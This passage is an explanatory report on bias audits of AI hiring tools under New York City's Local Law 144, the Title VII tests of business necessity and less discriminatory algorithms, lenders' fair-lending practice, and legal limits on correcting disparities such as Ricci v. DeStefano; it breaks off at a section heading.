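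Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to run a system on inputs they choose and observe the results. The city does not require such access. An auditor can calculate every mandatory figure from a spreadsheet of past results without running the tool.

Before using the tool, the employer must post these items on its website:

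- the date of the audit, and the source and an explanation of the data
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each category
- the number of people whose sex, race or ethnicity is unknown
- the date the employer began using the tool

An audit is valid for a year. Employers must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting an alternative process. The rule does not require employers to grant the request, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out".

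Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) states that the law relies on the four-fifths rule, but neither the law nor DCWP's rule adopts that threshold. An employer could therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, though rejected applicants could still cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

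### The two formulas

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio by dividing each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate.

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor first finds the median score of the whole sample. A category's *scoring rate* is the share of its members who score above that median, and

impact ratio = category's scoring rate / scoring rate of the highest-scoring category

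The two can be far apart. In the running example, the impact ratio for the 100 interviews is 0.58. If the top 500 includes 315 members of group A and 185 members of group B, the scoring rates are 315/600 (52.5%) and 185/400 (46.3%), and their ratio is 0.88. Both ratios describe the same ranking, but someone who saw only the 0.88 would have little reason to worry about the interviews.

The median is a sensible cut-off for an employer that advances half its applicants, but few vacancies have room for that many through the whole hiring process. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, reported in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year, about 29 for each. The rule sets only minimum requirements, so an auditor can also report the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses.

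### The case against the median

DCWP's first draft compared the groups' average scores. DCWP then proposed using the median instead. The AI governance company Holistic AI warned that the new measure could be misleading when scores are *bimodal*, meaning that they cluster at two levels, but DCWP adopted it anyway.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) sets out Holistic AI's objection in full. In one of its examples, two groups have bell-shaped scores that average 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Half of each group scores above 50, so the city's ratio is 1.00. But if the standard deviations, which measure spread, are 6 and 14, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second pass a cut-off of 60, and the ratio is 0.20.

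They propose two alternatives, both of which use every possible cut-off. If R(p) is a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a share p of all applicants, the measures are

average ratio = ∫ R(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

passing share = the share of values of p for which R(p) ≥ 0.8

In the running example, the ratio is 0.67 among the first 200 applicants and 0.83 among the first 400. If it rises steadily down the list, it reaches 0.8 between those two points, so the passing share is between 60% and 80%. Filippi and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for both the ratio and the passing share, and the tool's passing share would be too low.

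These measures also have a weakness, because in their simplest form they give as much weight to a cut-off that rejects 5% of applicants as to one that rejects 95%. Filippi and colleagues allow for different weights, and they accept that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should test at that cut-off.

They also compared the measures on data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 with ten different models. The company passed candidates at a score of 50. Testing each model for gender and for ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the median and the real cut-off put at least one group on different sides of 0.8:

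| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Black | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.80 (just below the line) | 0.91 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The first disagreement is trivial, and in the second the median exaggerated the disparity. In the other two, the median clearly hid a disparity. But this was an easy test for the median, because the company's cut-off was 50, the middle of its scale. If the scores had been symmetrical around 50, the median would also have been 50 and the two measures would have agreed exactly. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates has more reason to distrust this measure, because its cut-off is far above the median.

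### Checking the data behind the ratios

DCWP's rule includes a worked example of an audit, with imaginary applicants, and its figures are inconsistent. The table for race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, giving a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97. The table that also divides applicants by sex lists 205 Hispanic men, of whom 90 were selected, and 190 Hispanic women, of whom 82 were selected. Together that is 172 of 395, or 43.5%. The second table has 13 fewer Hispanic applicants, which can't explain why it has 32 fewer selections. The two tables match for every other race, so the error is probably in the first table, and the correct ratio would be 0.84. A reader can check a real audit the same way in about two minutes.

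**Missing data.** The example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex, race or ethnicity, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. Without them, the women's impact ratio is 0.98. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, it would be 0.81. The employer has to publish the number of people left out but not how many of them the tool selected, so a reader can't narrow this range much. DCWP also forbids auditors to infer the missing traits, so they can't estimate race from surnames and addresses.

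**Pooled data.** An employer may rely on an audit that combines many employers' results, provided it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose the company in the running example joins a pool in which other employers selected 10% of 20,000 applicants from each group. The pooled ratio is 0.99, and the company can publish that instead of its own 0.58.

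The data may also come from another place or period. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm Eticas.ai sells audits, saw population figures in some published audits that made them doubt the applicants were from New York. They recommend requiring audits to use data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. Because auditors depend on the records the client supplies, the two writers also want regulators to re-examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth.

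An employer that has too little data for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data, which the auditor or vendor could have constructed. The employer must explain where the test data came from. DCWP does not define "statistically significant".

**Small categories.** An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that this systematically excludes some groups. Native American women, for example, are about 0.1% of the city's population, and women of two or more races are 1.8%. This objection slightly overstates the exclusion, because the employer must still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate, and a reader can divide that rate by the highest one to calculate the ratio.

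Impact ratios are worth checking even for groups small enough to leave out of the audit. In DCWP's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women, who are one such group. This is weak evidence, though, because the tool selected 7 of only 17 women, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

A group's percentage of the applicants is also a poor guide to whether its figures are reliable. DCWP's second example, a tool that scores "culture fit", has 168 applicants, so the auditor must include a category of only four people, Pacific Islander men. Three of them scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100% and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. On a platform with a million applicants, the same rule would let an auditor omit the ratio for a category of 19,000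 people.

### Compliance after 2023

Few employers seem to have published audits or the required notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. By early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 44 published reports covering 116 audits.

These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be violating the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. The published audits also can't show how hiring tools in general perform. Nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, but an employer with a worse result could give the tool's score less weight, fall outside the law and publish nothing.

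Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. One reason was that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, found that DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 line, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

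DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public postings. Researchers had already identified all 32 as having published audits, so no review of this group could have found employers that posted nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations in the report. These refusals are important despite being few, because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved.

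A full year of unaudited use could cost an employer about $547,000, because each day is a separate violation. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. An employer that expects nobody to check may still prefer that risk to publishing a low impact ratio that claimants could use against it.

### Changes in 2026

The audit requirements appear unchanged. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described the same duties in August, and DCWP's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists only the 2021 law and the existing rule. But the New York City Council did pass *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

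Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a more aggressive approach with him from the Federal Trade Commission. These changes affect all of the agency's work, including consumer protection, so they are only indirect evidence about hiring audits.

Connecticut's new AI law, effective October 2027, borrows from New York's. It requires employers to notify applicants and employees about automated tools but does not require bias audits, which are central to New York's law. As in California, evidence of anti-bias testing can count in discrimination cases.

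### Questions to ask of any audit

1. Whose applicants are in the data, and how many came from this employer, for this kind of job?
2. Which stage does the audit cover: the tool's output, the interviews or the job offers?
3. Which cut-off did the auditor use, and does the employer use the same one?
4. Which groups are missing, and how many people are of unknown sex or race?
5. How many people are in the group with the highest rate, and in the group with the lowest?
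6. Do the counts agree from one table to the next?
7. Did the auditor run the tool, or only check figures that the company supplied?
8. Has the vendor changed the model since the audit?

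## Justifying a disparity and looking for a less discriminatory model

An audit can show that the hiring tool in the running example has an impact ratio of 0.58, but not whether the employer may keep using the tool. That depends on the remaining steps of the Title VII test, business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) reduces business necessity to a question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

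### Validating a hiring test

Employers have traditionally answered that question with a validation study, and the Uniform Guidelines accept several kinds. A *content* study shows that the test is a sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A *construct* study shows that the test measures a trait, such as spatial reasoning, and that the job requires it. A *criterion* study compares people's scores with a measure of how well they do the job. An employer with a machine-learned score will usually need a criterion study, since a pattern of words in a résumé is neither a sample of the work nor a recognised trait.

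A criterion study measures the correlation, r, between scores and performance. Under the Guidelines, this correlation should generally be statistically significant, but even a weak correlation can be significant in a large sample. Among 1,000 employees, a correlation of 0.1 is clearly significant, although the score then accounts for only 1% of the variation in performance (r²). The Guidelines therefore state that agencies will look closely at a weak correlation from a large sample if the adverse impact is large. They also call for stronger evidence from an employer that ranks people by score, if ranking has a greater adverse impact than a pass mark would. Evidence that people who score above 60 outperform those who score below it is only weak evidence that an applicant with 91 will outperform one with 89.

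The Supreme Court rejected a criterion study in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A North Carolina paper mill had compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court objected that nobody could tell which qualities the supervisors had judged. It also objected that the study covered experienced white employees, while the mill gave the tests to applicants who were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. A developer who trains a hiring model on managers' ratings of past hires could face both objections.

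### When the model predicts the wrong outcome

Even perfect accuracy is poor evidence that a model is job-related if the model predicts the wrong thing. Suppose an employer has 500 workers in each of two groups, A and B, and 250 in each group do good work. Managers give a top rating to 200 of the good workers in A but only 125 of those in B, and to nobody else. A vendor then builds a model that predicts top ratings without error.

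Measured against the managers' ratings, the model has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both groups, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold exactly. Yet it selects 80% of the good workers from A and 50% of those from B, and its impact ratio is 0.625. The employer could present perfect accuracy figures for a tool that reproduces its managers' bias. Better engineering wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the ratings perfectly. The employer would have to change the target, for example to errors in the work or results on a realistic task.

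A target can also be unbiased and still have little to do with the job. A model that predicts who will stay for two years may favour applicants who live near the workplace, and those applicants may in fact stay longer. The employer would still have to explain why staying for two years matters in that position. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas note in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that claimants can challenge the data, the inputs and the predicted outcome, as well as the model itself.

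The model of managers' ratings would pass easily under the 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" would fail. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines' validation requirements "radically deviate" from the business necessity defence, the legal publisher Mondaq reports. Former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The government has not gone as far in its own hiring. When the federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from its regulations in July, it emphasised that agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

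### Equally accurate models that select different people

If the employer proves necessity, the dispute moves to less discriminatory alternatives. Many models can be equally accurate and still select different people, which researchers call *model multiplicity*, so a gap that developers often defend as necessary for accuracy may be avoidable. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes *predictive multiplicity*, where equally accurate models make different predictions about particular people, from *procedural multiplicity*, where models work differently inside but may still make the same decisions. For instance, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, can be as accurate as a simple linear formula. Two models can have different impact ratios only if they select different people.

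In the running example, 75 of the 100 people the tool interviewed were supposedly qualified. A second model might also find 75 qualified people but choose 66 applicants from A and 34 from B:

| | Current model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewed from A and B | 72 and 28 | 66 and 34 |
| Qualified, among the 100 (supposed) | 75 | 75 |
| Selection rates | 12% and 7% | 11% and 8.5% |
| Impact ratio | 0.58 | 0.77 |
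| z | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The second model still falls short of the four-fifths threshold, but an alternative only has to reduce the disparity. Switching to it would change the outcome for at least 12 applicants, including at least six from group A who would lose their interviews. Whether an employer may lawfully choose a model because of its effect on groups is a separate question.

### When a better model exists, and whether anyone can find it

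Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is reasonably projected to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. For their proofs, they measure a model's value to the firm as

utility = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate

where λ is the weight the firm gives to false positives. Let group 1 be the one with the higher base rate. The key threshold is

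U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and b₁ and b₂ are the base rates. If decisions can be randomised, a rule with equal selection rates and at least the current model's utility exists exactly when that utility is no higher than U*.

The running example has 600 applicants from A and 400 from B, with base rates of 1/3 and 1/4, so 300 applicants are qualified and 700 are not. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.95. The tool's true positive rate is 75/300 and its false positive rate is 25/700, so its utility is only 0.21. It misses 225 qualified applicants, which leaves the employer many others to choose from. The employer could in principle use the same 100 interviews to see 60 qualified people from A and 40 from B.

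This refutes the claim that different base rates make a gap unavoidable, except for models that are already almost perfect. It doesn't show that the employer could build the better model. The proof covers every possible way of selecting people, including ways that depend on knowing in advance who is qualified, which no résumé contains. Laufer and colleagues caution that the result doesn't guarantee that alternatives are available or easy to find.

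They also prove that deciding whether any better rule exists is NP-complete, even for a firm that knows the true chance that each type of applicant is qualified. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But an efficient method can get as close as the firm likes to the smallest possible gap. If the law requires an alternative to be *significantly* less discriminatory, a firm that has come close enough faces little risk that a claimant will find one, and a claimant who does find a large improvement has evidence that the firm didn't look very hard. This result again assumes knowledge that real firms lack.

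### Whether the improvement holds up on new data

An alternative can look better on past records but do worse on future applicants. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a rule that selects exactly the people in the firm's development data who turned out well, plus everyone who has applied since. This rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data, so it would beat the firm's model on both measures, yet it would be useless for hiring.

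Developers normally guard against such rules by testing on data they have held back. A court has no such data if the claimant has already seen all the records. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to consider an alternative's complexity when judging whether it can reasonably be expected to work on new people. Measured results are a fair guide when the two models are of the same type, but a weaker one when a claimant proposes replacing a simple formula with a large neural network.

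The choice of data also affects whether a firm should be held liable. Suppose two models look identical during development and the firm picks one at random. A year of real applicants then shows that the other would have had a smaller gap between groups. This is a good reason to switch models, but not to hold the firm liable for its original choice. Laufer and colleagues would judge the firm's past conduct on the data available before release and use all the data to decide what it should do next.

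They also tested a very simple search. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, varying either the random sample of training data or the random starting number, called the *seed*. They drew up to 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured it on another. The table compares the chosen version with the average one on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

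| Model | What varied | Change in gap, percentage points | Change in utility | How often the choice had the smallest gap on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

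Every reduction in the gap was statistically significant, and for random forests utility also rose. For comparison, the second model in the hiring example narrows the gap by 2.5 points. On a second dataset, German Credit, the search did not significantly reduce the gap. That dataset is much smaller, and its models had almost no gap to begin with.

The last column shows that, with random forests, the search usually passed over a version that later proved less discriminatory than the one it chose. If courts treated every such rejected version as proof of wrongdoing, a firm that searched in good faith would be worse off than one that trained a single model.

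### When a firm can stop searching

A developer could keep retraining forever, and regulators have been inconsistent about how much effort they expect. The federal housing department stated in 2020 that defendants need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative. In 2023 it stated that an alternative doesn't fail just because it costs somewhat more. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a stopping rule that puts an upper bound on how much one more model could be expected to help.

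The firm trains models one at a time and keeps the one with the smallest gap. After t models, where t is at least 2, the expected improvement from the next is at most

u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

Here u is the smallest gap so far, which is also the most the next model could remove. The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the current best. The firm stops when the whole expression falls below the cost of training a model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The guarantee fails with probability at most δ, however late the firm stops.

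Suppose the hiring company has trained 100 models, the best has a gap of 2.5 points, and δ is 5%. The next model has at most a 7.4% chance of having a smaller gap, and the expected improvement is at most 0.18 points. Moving one interview from A to B narrows the gap by 0.42 points, so the expected gain is less than half an interview. The 7.4% limit is cautious because it also has to cover unlucky runs. On average, a 101st model drawn from the same source beats the previous 100 only about 1% of the time.

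The guarantee assumes that the firm fixes its training procedure in advance, that the models are independent draws from it, and that each is accurate enough to use. It also assumes that when a new model sets a record low score on test data, luck accounts for at least as much of that score as it did for the previous record. The guarantee doesn't cover a firm that adjusts each new model in response to the last one.

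Hays and colleagues tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data with three common types of model. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models, and they repeated this 45 times. The models often differed by about 20% in disparity, but their accuracy differed by less than 5% in almost every combination. After about 60 models, each additional model brought a gain of only hundredths of a percent, and in several combinations the gains were already tiny before the tenth. The rule generally stopped tens of models later than it would have with perfect information, and it did worse on the mortgage data and with logistic regression.

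Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so it is hard to excuse a firm that tries only one. But real credit models use far more records and inputs. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger datasets to vary less and cost more to train, so a firm cannot treat training 60 models as a safe harbour.

A firm could also meet the stopping rule quickly by choosing a procedure whose results hardly vary. The resulting certificate would be valid, but it would cover only that procedure and would not rule out narrowing the gap with different inputs or a better target. An outsider can still use the stopping point to calculate a limit on how high the firm must have rated the cost of another model relative to a smaller gap.

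### Showing that an alternative exists without building it

Rejected applicants usually can't retrain the employer's model, because they have neither the model nor the data. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose that claimants prove a less discriminatory alternative exists without building it. Claimants would estimate the *Pareto frontier*, which is the lowest prediction error that any model of a given size can achieve at each level of disparity. If the employer's model lies well away from the frontier, the employer could have used one with less disparity and no more error.

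The method uses a *scaling law*, a formula for how performance changes with the size of a model and its training data. It treats the error on the frontier as the sum of two parts. One depends on the gap in selection rates and gives the curve its shape. The other falls roughly in proportion to

1/N^α + 1/D^β

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and α and β are constants. A larger model therefore moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. The claimant trains small models with different penalties for unequal selection, fits the curve to the best of them, and then substitutes the size of the employer's model.

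The employer would have to disclose test data, a small sample of training data, and the approximate values of N and D, but not the model itself. Cen and colleagues calculate that as few as seven small models could be enough, because the formula has seven constants.

The supporting theorem has demanding conditions. Group membership must be unrelated to the other inputs, which is rarely true of résumés, and it must affect the outcome by a constant amount. The best models must also fit both groups' patterns with similar errors. Cen and colleagues relaxed the condition about inputs in an experiment with 10,000 simulated people, each described by 20 numbers. The predicted curves matched the measured ones well, but not perfectly.

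All these tests used synthetic data and varied the size of the model but not the amount of training data. They also used 100 penalty settings with three runs each, so they are not evidence that seven models would be enough in practice. Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because a search with small models can miss good models but will not turn up ones that don't exist. That is true of the models a claimant actually trains, but less certain for the extrapolation, since several sets of constants fitted the same points and could put the frontier for a large model in different places.

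A court may also want more than proof that a less discriminatory model exists. Title VII refers to an alternative that the employer *refuses to adopt*, and an employer can hardly refuse to adopt a model known only as a point on a curve. Cen and colleagues say they cannot predict how courts would react, but suggest that the estimate could at least support a request for access to the employer's model, which seems the more realistic use for now.

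### How American lenders search in practice

Lenders have more experience with this work than employers. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team dedicated to monitoring compliance.

Lenders usually begin by rating each model's risk, and they scrutinize most closely the models that approve loans or set prices. They then remove protected traits and obvious proxies from the inputs, ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and check how strongly it correlates with a protected trait. Some lenders keep lists of variables that they forbid (red), investigate (yellow) or allow (green).

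Lenders also test their riskiest models for disparate impact. Many use impact ratios or standardised differences in average scores, usually with race estimated from names and addresses. One lender compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with the rates in its past loans, and treats a match as a sufficient business justification. A match doesn't rule out a less discriminatory model, because two models can predict the same average default rate for a group and still approve different numbers of its members. Testing mostly covers race and sex, although the law protects several other traits. One engineer said lenders saw no need to go further while regulators were satisfied.

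Practice varies most in the search for alternatives. Most participants described *drop-one* analysis, which means removing each input in turn and retraining the model without it. Several considered the method obsolete for machine learning, probably because when hundreds of inputs overlap, the others make up for the missing one. A few lenders instead trained thousands of candidates and chose the least discriminatory among those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. One lawyer's bank often skipped the statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, because it wasn't sure what it would change in response to the results.

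Lenders also disagree about how much performance to give up to reduce a disparity. Some accept no loss, and one vendor had heard modellers call a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure meaningful. Another participant pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. If they can accept that decline, it is hard to argue that the business cannot accept a smaller loss to reduce a disparity.

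Internal rules also hinder the search for a less discriminatory model. Many lenders withhold demographic data, and often the test results, from the people who build the models because they fear disparate treatment claims. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but weren't told what was wrong with it. Business executives make the final decision and can reject an alternative as too expensive. Much of the work therefore goes into memos that justify a disparity to regulators.

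Black and colleagues nevertheless credit routine supervision with creating a minimum standard that other industries lack. Bank examiners inspect lenders whether or not anyone has complained, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for someone to file a charge. A lawyer at one lender said the team documented its searches more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of a lawsuit. Participants also said settlements with other lenders helped them argue for stricter tests at their own.

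This is good evidence of what motivates compliance staff, but weaker evidence that supervision reduces discrimination. The study didn't measure disparities before and after an examination, or compare similar lenders with and without one. It included no small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their work favourably or left out sensitive details. Some of the worst practices, such as refusing to accept any loss of performance, also developed under supervision.

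The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, so they describe a system that has since lost much of its federal backing. Black and colleagues report that even before the rule changed, the CFPB had announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. That memo removed much of the incentive for lenders who searched for less discriminatory models mainly because they expected an examination.

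## Correcting a disparity without unlawful treatment by group

A company that finds a disparity in its hiring tool can reduce it in several ways, which differ in how directly they use group membership. Legal risk mostly rises in the order shown here.

| Correction | What the company uses group membership for |
| --- | --- |
| Wider recruitment | Deciding where to advertise |
| Better outcome labels | Checking whether the old labels underrate a group |
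| Dropping weak proxies | Finding inputs that widen the gap but barely help prediction |
| Choosing among models | Comparing the effects of finished models |
| Training with a fairness constraint | Teaching the model, but not scoring applicants |
| Group-specific thresholds | Deciding which cut-off each applicant must meet |
| Re-ranking to a quota | Deciding who gets each place |

Quotas and separate thresholds for each group can give two people with the same score different results because of their group. The other corrections apply one rule to all applicants.

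A fairness constraint is the hardest of these to classify. An ordinary model learns by minimising its prediction errors. A constrained one minimises something like

prediction error + λ × |selection rate of A − selection rate of B|

where a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. The developer needs to know the group of each person in the training data, but the finished model doesn't need to know an applicant's group. It might simply give everyone less credit for long experience, because more members of group A have it.

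### Seven interviews

In the running example, the tool chose 72 people from group A and 28 from group B for 100 interviews, an impact ratio of 0.58. To reach 0.8, the company would have to interview 65 from A and 35 from B, which gives a ratio of 0.81. Seven people from A would lose their interviews to seven from B.

If the groups are evenly mixed around the cut-off, the earlier figures for this ranking put the seven from A between about 90th and 100th place, and the seven from B between about 101st and 121st. The differences in score may be tiny, but each of the seven from A would have had an interview if they had belonged to B.

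The company could avoid taking interviews away by adding 11 for group B, making 111 in total. But it would still use a lower cut-off for B than for A.

The less discriminatory model described earlier selected 66 people from A and 34 from B for interviews, almost the same result as the other correction. American law may still treat the two corrections very differently.

### The ban on adjusting scores

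Title VII, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, forbids employers to adjust applicants' scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991, when some public employment services were reporting each applicant's score as a percentile within their own racial group. Lowering the cut-off for group B or re-ranking the list to reach 35 would break the rule on its face.

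An employer would gain little by arguing that a score based on a résumé is not a "test", a word the provision doesn't define. Title VII separately forbids refusing to hire someone because of race or sex. An employer can be liable even if race was only one of its reasons, and business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination.

The Wisconsin Attorney General read the ban more narrowly in *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), an opinion on "expanded certification", the practice of adding candidates from under-represented groups to the list that a hiring manager may consider. The attorney general concluded that Congress had not unambiguously forbidden this, partly because Senator Edward Kennedy had described a cut-off as the minimum score needed for consideration. On that reading, the 11 extra interviews might be lawful. But this is one state official's opinion, and the Supreme Court's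 later reasoning makes it risky to rely on.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city had to promote from the top of the list, and all ten people eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city discarded the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had probably earned promotion then sued, and they won 5–4 in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

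The Court held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment, even if the city's motives were good. The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate-impact liability could never justify such a step, and the city argued that good faith was enough. The Court rejected both arguments. To justify such a step, an employer needs "a strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did nothing.

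New Haven's pass rates were far below the four-fifths threshold, but the Court did not consider that gap enough. The city also needed evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative, and it had neither. The firm that wrote the exams had interviewed officers, ridden with them on duty and deliberately included extra minority firefighters in its study of the job. The city had never asked for the firm's technical report.

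One alternative the city suggested was to change the exam weights from 60% written and 40% oral to 30% written and 70% oral, which would have allowed it to consider three Black candidates for the open posts. The U.S. Supreme Court found no evidence that the new weights were equally valid. It added that switching to them could well have violated the ban on altering scores by race, even though they would have applied to every candidate alike. An employer that replaces its model after seeing who would get interviews could face the same objection, even if the new model ignores race.

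Like New Haven, the hiring company in the running example starts with a large gap between groups. It may have better evidence than New Haven did, because its tests showed that the second model found just as many qualified people. Those results give the company at least some basis for believing that an equally valid alternative exists.

The exception in Ricci depends on how far disparate-impact liability extends. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of Title VII, employers could justify a disparity more easily. They would then face less liability, which would make a race-based correction harder to justify under the exception.

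### Choosing a model before anyone applies

The Court left employers more freedom before a test is given. It wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, at that stage, how to design the test to provide a fair opportunity for everyone regardless of race. Much of the Court's concern was for people who had relied on the exam. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, said he had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and help with reading them, and had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day.

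A company that adopts the second model before a vacancy opens is in a much better legal position than one that re-ranks its 100 chosen applicants, because nobody yet has an interview to lose. This is true even though the numbers are nearly the same.

This approach still carries some legal risk, because the Court was describing fair design, not a search for a particular racial result. If a developer trains 100 models and keeps the one that reaches 0.8, its records will show that race or sex decided the choice. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considers an employer that uses race in a promotion model to offset the disparity a race-blind version would produce. It warns that courts haven't settled the question, but concludes that anti-discrimination law leaves some room for race-aware design. Scherer, King and Mrkonich propose in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* that courts accept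 certain fairness techniques without treating them as disparate treatment, but employers can't yet assume that courts will do so.

Software also makes it harder to separate designing a test from giving it, because a vendor may update a model while applications are coming in. An employer would be wise to compare models on past data, change models between vacancies, and record why the new model is at least as good at predicting job performance.

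### The 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The decision rested on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause and on Title VI, so it doesn't directly govern private employers.

*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) had already warned that courts would probably treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action". Earlier admissions cases required universities to consider each applicant as an individual and barred fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. A model that consists of numerical weights would have difficulty meeting these requirements. According to Stanford HAI, a university research institute, the paper's proposed solution relies on a separate line of cases permitting racial preferences in government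 contracts. In its 2023 ruling, the Court wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it", which makes this solution look less promising.

The Court also wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". This matters for anyone who chooses a neutral rule because of its effect on groups, but the Court did not settle when such a choice is unlawful.

### The Montgomery County schools case

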